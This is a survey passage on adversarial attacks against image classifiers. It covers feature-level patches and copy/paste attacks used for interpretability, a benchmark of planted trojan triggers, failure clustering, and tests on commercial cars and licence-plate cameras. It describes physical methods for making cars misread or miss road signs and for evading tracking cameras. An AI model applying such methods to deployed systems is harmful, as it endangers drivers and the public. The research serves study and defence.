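The correlation between lower dimension and higher robustness is more impressive because none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce these dimensions. But adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The measurements of dimension and distance also overlap. Random noise spans all 3,072 dimensions, so a sample that reaches the confident region after moving only a little keeps most of them. The figure of 3,060 is therefore largely another sign that noise lies very close to a confident answer, and does not independently measure the whole set. That closeness is still striking. Distances from noise also track distances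 from real photographs, which matter more for adversarial examples.

On this account, almost every image lies close to the region of every class, so a search will succeed from nearly anywhere and towards nearly any target. A successful probe therefore reveals little about any particular pattern. The account fits the ease of targeted attacks on standard networks, but it does not explain why separately trained networks respond to the same perturbation, since two networks could both have enormous regions with boundaries in different places. Salvatore and colleagues in turn object that non-robust features cannot be the full explanation, because robust networks not only ignore certain features but also assign a smaller set of images to each class.

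### What a successful perturbation exposes

Suppose a small perturbation makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat. If non-robust features are responsible, the perturbation contains something that real pictures of cats also contain. A new network trained on many such images, all relabelled "cat", should then recognise some real cats. In that case, the adversarial example reveals a property of the training data, and a better network trained in the same way on the same pictures would probably have the same weakness.

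If interference is responsible, the angles between the classes' directions inside the network should predict how much the perturbation affects other classes, such as horse and ship. The perturbation would then be evidence of how the network represents those classes. Giving the network more room, or arranging its features differently, could remove the weakness without changing the photographs.

If the shape of the decision regions causes the failures, the particular perturbation matters much less, because many unrelated changes would also have fooled the classifier. Blocking one would leave the others. A researcher would learn more by measuring how far typical images are from each class's region than by studying the pattern in any one perturbation.

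More than one of these descriptions can fit the same case. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the data determined how the network arranged its features, which in turn determined where the boundaries lay. A perturbation that transfers widely could reflect all three. Nakkiran's perturbations, by contrast, expose a peculiarity of one trained network. They fool that network at almost the same rate as a standard attack, but they rarely fool a network trained from another random start, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the classes.

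## Tests of whether attacks help people find a model's flaws

An engineer who learns that a perturbation can fool a classifier still has to work out what is wrong with the classifier. Most image perturbations give little help, because they look like noise even when amplified enough to see. Pixel-level patches are visible, but they are mostly fine, dense patterns without any object a person could name.

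Some researchers have therefore built attacks from features that people can describe and tested whether the descriptions are useful. They either predict a new error from the description and check whether it occurs, or plant a flaw in a network and check whether people can identify it from the attack.

### Patches from an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, started from BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Changing the activations inside such a generator tends to alter a shape, a colour or a texture in the picture, where an ordinary attack alters separate pixels. The researchers kept the generator's weights fixed and looked for a change δ to the activations in one of its layers:

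minimise over δ:  E_(x, t, l)[ L(A(x, δ, t, l), y*) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ].

Here A runs the altered generator to produce a patch, transforms the patch and pastes it into a photograph. The average is over photographs x, transformations t and locations l, as with the toaster patch, but the toaster patch was made by optimising its pixels directly.

R is a penalty that keeps the patch easy to describe. A patch that makes a network output "fly" because it looks like a fly would teach an engineer little, so the full version of R also tries to disguise the patch as something else:

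R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·F + λ₃·H − λ₄·L′.

- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term discourages noise.
- F is large when a network trained to recognise generated pictures judges the patch to be fake.
- H is the entropy of a classifier's output for the patch alone. It is low when the classifier is confident that the patch shows one particular class.
- L′ is the same classifier's loss for the target class, again for the patch alone. The minus sign rewards patches that do not resemble the target.

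The disguise works only partly. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and markings also resemble a pufferfish's, and these may stand out more when the patch is small. The researchers concede that a patch is arguably not adversarial to the extent that it looks like its target.

The researchers compared seven versions of the method. With each version, they made 250 patches that the network did not classify as the target when shown the patch alone. The pixel-level version was the least effective at fooling the network. As in the toaster experiment, small photographs of the real target worked much less well than the patches, giving the target class a mean probability of only 0.24%.

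Casper and colleagues also tested disguised patches physically. They made 100, printed the ten that had worked best digitally, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a lemon and a backpack. The network classified every object correctly without a patch. When a patch was present, it gave the target class a mean probability of 31.2%, more than half the digital figure. The standard deviation was 31.8 percentage points, so some combinations worked well and others hardly at all. Because only the ten best patches were printed, the mean doesn't represent a typical patch.

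### From coloured circles to a traffic light

One attack was designed to make a ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, mistake bees for flies. A pixel-level patch made for the same purpose showed only fine patterns, but the generated patches showed coloured circles. This suggests the hypothesis that the network tends to classify a bee as a fly when colourful balls are beside it.

The hypothesis could easily be wrong. A generated patch may contain a pattern that people overlook, which Casper and colleagues call a "hidden motif", and that pattern might fool the network while the circles have no effect. Everyone who looked at the patch might then agree on a description unrelated to the error.

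To find out, the researchers used a copy/paste attack, which means they pasted one natural image into another to see whether the network would misclassify the result. They added a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles. Nobody had optimised the photograph against this network, so it was unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before they added the traffic light and "fly" a probability of 97% afterwards.

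This test could have proved the prediction wrong, because a photograph of a traffic light should have had little effect if a hidden pattern had caused the original errors. The check on "nobody" used similar reasoning and showed that words the gradient search had not selected also worked as triggers. But a traffic light has other properties besides coloured circles, such as a dark casing and straight edges, and it covers part of the picture. Changing its colours and shape separately would show which of them matters.

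The researchers also selected their examples. They allowed themselves up to ten natural images for each successful attack, and they published the six of 50 bee photographs in which the traffic light raised the probability of "fly" most. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists and that a person can find it by looking at the patches, but not how often a traffic light would make the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

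The effect also depends on the picture containing a bee, so "coloured circles mean fly" would be too broad a description. When the researchers optimised patches to make the network classify pictures of traffic lights as flies, the patches had different features, and the natural images they chose on that basis did not cause the intended error. This dependence on the bee may explain why a simpler tool missed the weakness. The researchers generated images that activated "fly" as strongly as possible, without any bee in the picture, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. A similar comparison for elephants did not reveal that adding a blue object to a picture of an Indian elephant could make the network output "African elephant".

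Some of the associations the patches reveal are desirable. Patches for "barbershop" showed the stripes of a barber's pole, which are good evidence of a barbershop. Patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues regard as a harmful bias. The attack reveals both kinds of association in the same way, so a person has to judge which ones are flaws.

### Baseballs, air tanks and noodles

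Researchers had already designed copy/paste attacks without an adversarial search. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, recorded how the layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responded to parts of a million training images. They grouped similar responses and generated a picture for each group to make a map of features the network had learned. They could then see which features favoured one class over another.

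In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball's seam. The network apparently used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. As expected from the map, adding a small baseball to a photo of a grey whale changed the output to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball". The network also seemed to recognise a diver's air tank with features it used for steam locomotives, which helped the researchers change the output from "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Adding noodles to a frying pan pushed the output towards "wok", but less strongly.

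Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each of these comparisons on 1,000 training images of the original class. The output changed to the target class in about two-fifths of the images, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also pasted in random-noise patches to check that the attack was not just covering the original object. These larger tests are better evidence of a recurring failure than the hand-picked bees, though choosing the best corner again favours the attack.

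Carter and colleagues acknowledged that optimised adversarial patches fool networks much more reliably than their own attacks, which they valued because people had designed them from an understanding of the model. They also warned that many pairs of classes do not yield a patch like theirs and that they had tested only one network.

### An automated search for copy/paste attacks

All these attacks needed a person to study strange pictures and think of a similar object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). To find images that turn envelopes into cartons, for example, it works as follows:

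1. Generate 30 patches that make the network output "carton" for pictures of envelopes, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record the activations in its last internal layer.
3. Choose the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the generated patches. Leave out any image for which "carton" is among the network's ten most probable classes.
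4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of envelopes at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "carton" most.

The search compares images by their effect on the network, so it can match a generated patch with an object that a person would not have thought of. In this case it returned pictures of cats. Casper and colleagues attribute this error to a bias in the dataset. They think other errors occur because the network represents different things in nearly the same way. For example, red or orange cars push it towards "fiddler crab", and black and white birds push it towards "killer whale".

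SNAFUE found working attacks for all nine pairs of classes in earlier successful ImageNet studies, usually with similar objects. The researchers then ran it on 5,000 pairs, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural images the search returned, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, after subtracting the cases where the network already output the target class without a patch.

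This figure needs a baseline, because a patch can also contain legitimate evidence for the target class. As a control, the researchers cut patches from real pictures of the target and screened them the same way, and 10.4% reached the same threshold. Images that mostly showed something else were about two thirds as likely to reach it. The filter in step 3 is imperfect, however. When the goal was to make the classifier mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, for instance, the search returned pictures of African elephants, which reveal little that is surprising about the classifier.

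The method did much worse when the classes had little in common. The researchers paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, because a car that mistakes a clothed pedestrian for a traffic object could be dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural images worked on at least half of the clothing pictures, while the generated patches usually did. Natural objects thus mainly exposed weak boundaries between classes that the network already confused.

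People still have to interpret the results, and some sets of images have no clear common feature. The images that made the classifier mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog, variously included brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and inspection alone could not show which of these mattered. Casper and colleagues also used one program to caption the images and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats, but the summary for the fiddler crabs mentioned cars and omitted that they were red or orange.

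### A benchmark with planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's flaws, so it is hard to tell how many a tool has missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted twelve flaws, called trojans, in a ResNet50. Each trojan makes a chosen trigger produce a chosen wrong output. They then asked people to identify the triggers.

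They planted the trojans by training the network further on altered data. For each patch or style trojan, they added the trigger to about one training image in 3,000 and gave that image the wrong label. For each natural-feature trojan, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 that already contained the chosen object. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The table lists the trojans and how often each type worked on new images.

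| Type | Trigger | Trojans | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin monkey | 82.0–100% |
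| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 30.8–42.8% |

The researchers first tested 16 saliency tools, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. These tools give local explanations, each for a single image, so the researchers supplied images that already contained the patch triggers. For two networks, they measured how closely each tool's map matched the trigger's true position, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

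Even a perfect saliency map would have been of limited use here, because an engineer who already has pictures with the trigger has done much of the work. The main experiment therefore compared nine methods that generate or search for revealing images without this help:

- TABOR, an existing method for reconstructing trojan triggers;
- four versions of feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, either inside the network or at its output;
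- pixel-level adversarial patches;
- the generated patches from 2021, and a new version that retrains the generator to produce many different patches;
- SNAFUE.

For each trojan, every method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, which made the questions moderately difficult.

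SNAFUE and both versions of the generated patches were the best individual methods, but no individual method led participants to the right answer more than 49% of the time. If participants guessed at random whenever they failed to recognise a trigger, a score of 49% would mean they recognised about 42% of the triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave a higher score, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

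None of the methods revealed the style trojans, even though the trojans worked on 82% to 100% of images. A flaw can evidently affect the network strongly and still be hard for people to see. A style also affects the whole picture, while patch methods search for something that fits in a small square.

The survey may have overstated some results. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, but participants had to choose an answer, and the noise may have looked slightly more like the correct option than the others. Casper and colleagues suspect that this also happened with some style trojans. A score a little above 12.5% is therefore not good evidence that a method works. Also, an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would not have a list of eight possibilities or be told which class to investigate.

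Casper and colleagues caution that planting a trojan usually creates a strong link between trigger and output, so finding one "may be a much easier challenge than real-world debugging". The natural-feature trojans are probably the most realistic, since the network learned them from unaltered photographs with wrong labels, and they also worked less often. But the benchmark has only twelve trojans and one type of question, and the researchers do not think a poor score proves a tool has no value.

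### The 2024 competition

The benchmark was then used in a competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants had to beat the 49% record with a new method. They could also try to identify four other natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's official page, entrants could use any means for the second task but had only one guess per trojan.

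Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the generated patches. They also identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Angus Nicolson identified all four too, using TextCAVs, a method that estimates how sensitive a class is to a concept the user types in. Two other entries found three triggers, and an entry that used SNAFUE found one.

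The secret triggers are in some ways better evidence than the survey, because entrants had no options to choose from and the triggers were weak, with success rates between 17.6% and 40.0%. But the entrants were specialists, and both entries with perfect scores compared the altered network with a normal one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked concepts by how much more they affected the network with trojans than an ordinary ImageNet network. This comparison removes associations that both networks share. It would be much less useful for finding a flaw that comes from the ordinary training data, since a second network trained on the same data would probably have it too.

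An entry called Prototype Generation produced varied images that activated the target class, but its makers found that the strong natural features of the class tended to obscure the trojan. A network that outputs "cicada" for forks also has many features for actual cicadas, so a tool that looks for anything associated with "cicada" will mostly find those.

Casper and colleagues conclude that methods can now help people find every patch and natural-feature trojan in the benchmark. The style trojans remained hard to find, and the organisers could not tell whether current methods fail to capture styles or survey participants cannot recognise a style from the images.

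### Grouping failures and repairing them

A search can also return thousands of misclassified images, too many for a person to examine one at a time. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) groups similar failures so that a person can label a whole group at once and then correct the classifier.

Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code, in this case 10 or 15 numbers, and reconstructs the image from it. They add a little noise to the codes of training images, reconstruct the pictures, and keep those for which the classifier no longer outputs the original label. The noise might make a digit thinner or a sign darker, for example, so the results look more natural than pixel noise. Failures with similar codes tend to look alike. The method clusters the codes to find what Slack and colleagues call misclassification regions:

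A = { x : ‖q(x) − z‖ < r },  with more than half of the images in A misclassified.

Here q(x) is the code for image x, z is the centre of the region and r is its radius. For two of the datasets, five paid workers labelled each of ten sample images from a cluster. If most of the ten labels contradicted the classifier, Slack and colleagues gave the whole cluster the most common label. They then generated 256 more images from each region and trained the classifier further on these and the original data.

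In the table, SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The researchers measured the accuracy on regions using newly generated images that they had kept out of the extra training.

| Dataset | Regions found | Accuracy on regions, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| SVHN | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| German road signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

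Grouping the failures clearly improved accuracy. When the researchers trained only on the individual failures that workers had labelled, accuracy on the regions was only 58.3% for MNIST and 65.4% for SVHN. Some groups are also easy to describe. One consisted of thin 6s that the classifier mistook for 1s, and another of 50 km/h signs that it mistook for 80 km/h signs.

Slack and colleagues describe the effect on test accuracy as minor, but for road signs the error rate on ordinary test images rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. The evaluation images also came from the same small regions as the extra training images, so the improvement on those regions is less general than it looks. Real photographs of the same signs would be a harder test.

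Some of the supposed failures may also have been ambiguous images. On MNIST, an average of 78.9% of workers agreed with the majority label for images in the misclassification regions, compared with 87.2% for other generated images. On SVHN, agreement was 66.6% and 83.2%. If a third of workers disagree with the majority label, the classifier's answer is not clearly a mistake. Slack and colleagues labeled the road signs themselves because they did not expect the workers to know all 43 types of German sign.

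### Newer generators and automated investigators

More recent tools replace these generators with diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise and can follow a written description. *NatADiff* (2025) uses one to produce whole pictures that a classifier gets wrong, such as a tiger meant to be mislabeled as "toilet paper". The method also alters the image in various ways before it computes the classifier's gradient. These alterations weaken the signal from tiny pixel changes and encourage the diffusion model to add visible, meaningful features. In the paper's experiments, they slightly reduced image quality but made the pictures more similar to photographs known to fool classifiers.

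*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a text prompt instead of an image, searching for words that make a diffusion model produce images that strongly activate a chosen class. A language model then writes a report on what those images have in common. The method needs no training data, and the paper presents the report as a global explanation of the class.

They also had 100 participants compare the generated images with maps of the classifier's attention. Participants more often saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER's images than with those from an earlier diffusion method, which did better on shape, texture and colour. The study tested whether the images look relevant, but not whether they let a person predict an error, as the traffic light did, or identify a planted flaw.

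Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automate the prediction as well. Their system, SAIA, uses a language model to propose features that an image model may rely on and to test them by generating or editing pictures. It then checks its conclusion by generating new pictures with and without the suspected feature and seeing whether the image model's scores differ as expected. If they do not, it revises the conclusion and starts again. In one example, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears partly by an educational setting, then revised this to children playing with the bear. Most runs finish within two to four rounds.

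To evaluate SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of known dependency, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the bird is not on a beach. SAIA's conclusions improved with further rounds, and it consistently did better than versions without self-checking. But the researchers made each model by combining an object detector with a separate check for the chosen feature, and lowering the score when the feature was missing. Such a dependency follows a simple rule that can be put into words, so it is probably easier to find than one spread across a network's weights.

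SAIA also examined models that nobody had altered. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, a recent version of the detector in the stop-sign trials, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The features these models rely on aren't known in advance, so the evidence is the difference in scores between generated pictures with and without the feature. Testing YOLOv8 on photographs of pedestrians away from crosswalks would check the crosswalk finding more directly.

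## Tests on commercial cars and other deployed systems

A classifier in a car is one part of a larger system. A camera supplies images, a detector looks for road signs in each frame, and further software decides what to show the driver or whether to change the car's speed. A wrong output for a frame is a model failure. It becomes a system failure if the driver gets wrong information or the car acts on it. Many model failures never get that far, because the software can ignore errors in a few frames, but some designs let an error in a single frame through.

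Researchers have tested most road-sign attacks only on research models. Ji and colleagues, for example, printed their edge patches on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign, and ran photographs of the prints through GTSRB-CNN and similar networks. Commercial systems are harder to study because manufacturers keep their models secret, so researchers have to rely on attacks transferring from substitute models.

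### A misread speed limit in 2020

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an early test on commercial cars. The security company's researchers first made stickers that caused their own webcam-based classifier to mistake a 35 mph sign for a 45 mph sign. They then tested signs with stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X. Both cars used cameras from Mobileye, a supplier whose systems were in more than 40 million vehicles. A sticker on a 35 mph sign caused a Tesla's display to show a limit of 85 mph.

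The researchers removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. The Tesla's commercial system was easier to fool than the laboratory webcam classifier, which had needed four stickers in particular places. The car still displayed 85 when only a two-inch strip of black tape remained, lengthening the middle stroke of the 3.

The error could also affect the car's speed. In an early version of Tesla's cruise control, double-tapping a lever set the car to the speed limit it had detected. When the researchers did this after passing the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked well before it got there. The attack needed that sequence of actions, and one of the researchers, Steve Povolny, told Fortune (2020) that it was "quite improbable" anyone would use it before cars became fully autonomous. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not make the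 mistake, although McAfee describes its testing of that camera as very limited.

Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. If so, the taped sign is ambiguous rather than an adversarial example. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but someone who overlooks the tape could still read either number. Asking drivers what speed limit they read would have been a better test.

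### Published attacks on four car models

Both Teslas used the same camera chip, so the result could have been specific to that product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large-scale test across different commercial systems. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, for a total of five functions to attack.

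The researchers focused on hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a system from recognising a real sign. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. One was the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack. The others came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The 2022 paper had reported success against one unnamed commercial car.

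None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the models attacked in the original papers, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

They generated each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Three attacks, two substitutes and five functions gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres away. No map contains these temporary signs, so a car could not have identified them from map data.

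An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, this was before the car passed it. For a speed limit, it was as the car passed the sign, because all three cars with this function showed the new limit only then. Every function worked in every run with unaltered signs.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that hid the sign |
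|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of C2, worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. No attack worked on C2's speed-limit function.

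The original transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest rate failed on every car, while the one with the lowest hid a stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Success also depended on the substitute model. Eykholt and colleagues' attack worked on C2 when the researchers made it with Faster R-CNN but not with YOLO v5, while *Seeing isn't Believing* worked with YOLO v5 but not with Faster R-CNN.

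The individual cells are rough because each rests on only three runs. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as about 63%. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars. Wang and colleagues add that earlier tests on commercial cars had tried each attack only once.

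The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" seems too strong, because that figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four of those brands.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues looked for a design feature that could explain so many failures. They parked each car, held an ordinary sign in front of it for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been.

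C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. These three systems apparently store a sign's type and position until the car passes that position, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. C1 showed no evidence of it.

Such a memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store it. To fake a sign, it needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments, and treat them as independent. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each one, its overall chance is

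0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

An attack with only a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment succeeds overall with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

Outcomes in successive frames are not independent, because a pattern that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, which looks almost the same. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than calculated, and faking one is harder. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the overall chances would just be 90% for hiding and 10% for faking.

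Storing a single detection protects better against hiding attacks than the majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues had proposed, but it also lets one false detection put a sign on the dashboard.

Some attacks instead make a car read one sign as another, as the tape on the 35 mph sign did. Their success depends on whether a later detection replaces the stored one. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work when the car is close to the sign. Otherwise, it has to work at the farthest point where the system can store a detection. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

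### Recalculating the success of earlier attacks

Earlier studies usually reported the share of frames in which an attack worked, averaged over a range of distances. Suppose a hiding attack never works in the first half of an approach and always works in the second half. Its average is 50%, but a car with this kind of memory will store the sign in the first half and display it every time. A faking attack with the same pattern also averages 50%, but the car will always display the false sign.

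Wang and colleagues therefore propose two measures that take the memory into account:

hiding:  SysHA = f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n)

faking:  SysAA = 1 − (1 − g₁)^(m/n) · (1 − g₂)^(m/n) · … · (1 − gₙ)^(m/n)

with m = d / (v · t).

Here d is the distance over which the model would normally detect the sign, divided into n segments. The hiding attack works in a share fᵢ of the frames in segment i, and the faking attack works in a share gᵢ. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a detection, so it has m chances to store one on its way to the sign, or m/n in each segment. If each attack works in half the frames and m is 5, SysHA is 3% and SysAA is 97%.

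The researchers printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors on the models they were designed for. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign, followed by the average and SysHA.

| Distance from the sign | Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | *Seeing isn't Believing* | *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
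| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The stickers hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and the attack fails because of those close-range frames. When the researchers tested the same three attacks on six other research models, the average was 39.1% and SysHA was 12.6%.

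The choice of measure can also reverse which attack appears more successful. *Seeing isn't Believing* includes a hiding attack and a faking attack. When success was measured by frames against the original model, the hiding attack worked about three times as often as the faking attack. With memory included, the faking attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other models, the figures were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding.

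These percentages depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If t is one second, the car has about two chances to store the sign, and an attack with a 90% success rate per chance succeeds overall about 79% of the time. If t is a twentieth of a second, roughly one camera frame, the car has about 45 chances and the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues average over 20 values of t in this range and three speeds, so the SysHA values in the table are averages of very different success rates.

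The cars on the roof also drove at only 5 mph, which gave them about six times as many chances to detect each sign as they would have had at 30 mph. By the researchers' formula, the same hiding attacks could work better on an ordinary road, where cars drive faster.

Memory also cannot fully explain the results on the cars. All six attacks on C1's stop-sign function failed even though C1 had no such memory, and C2, the only car that an attack fooled, did have it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, which fits the results for C3 and C4, but something else must have protected C1 and made C2 vulnerable.

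### Fake signs on commercial cars

If one detection is enough, commercial cars should be easier to fool with a fake sign than with a hidden one. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* provided some earlier evidence for this in 2021, reporting that a sign projected from a drone made a commercial driver-assistance unit issue a false notification. But a person might also mistake a projected sign for a real one, so the result is weak evidence about differences between human and machine vision.

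Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a diffusion model guided by a detector to generate pictures that are less obviously signs. The pictures resemble graffiti or advertising logos, and some include pandas. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought such a picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign.

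The researchers then drove two commercial cars past the pictures, ten times for each scenario. A picture counted as successful if the dashboard or central screen showed the intended sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

This is consistent with the memory calculation, but it does not show that memory was responsible. Ma and colleagues' pictures of stop signs fooled eight research detectors in an average of 82.7% of simulated images, so they may work with little help from memory. Neither study discloses the makes of its cars, so readers can't tell whether any car appears in both. A direct comparison would use the same method to create hiding and faking attacks and test both on the same cars.

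An attack may also succeed too late to matter. A car can display a false speed limit after passing the sign, but it has to detect a fake stop sign while it still has time to stop. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues compared their fake stop sign with three earlier ones. The simulated car stopped for theirs in all ten runs and never for the others. Their sign worked from 30 metres, while one of the earlier designs worked only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to respond.

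The same method can test which features the research detectors rely on. Ma and colleagues used the generator to make stop signs with one feature missing. When they left out the lettering, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detectors still did so in 82% of cases. The detectors recognised a stop sign in 62% of cases without the usual shape and 69% without the usual colour. They apparently depend less on the word "STOP" than people do. It is unknown whether this is also true of the commercial systems, since the road tests used other signs.

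### A patterned car and a licence plate camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a camera made by Flock, a company whose licence plate readers are common in the United States. The pattern was meant to help people avoid automated tracking by preventing the camera's software from registering a vehicle, although the camera would still record the car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Swearingen also reported running about 31 million trials during development and producing patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors tested.

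Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that this was a single demonstration and that the video was not yet public. The result looked much weaker when the video came out in September. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the system was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it would save a photograph only at 75% or above. The camera still detected the car when its body was covered, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which made the car impractical to drive.

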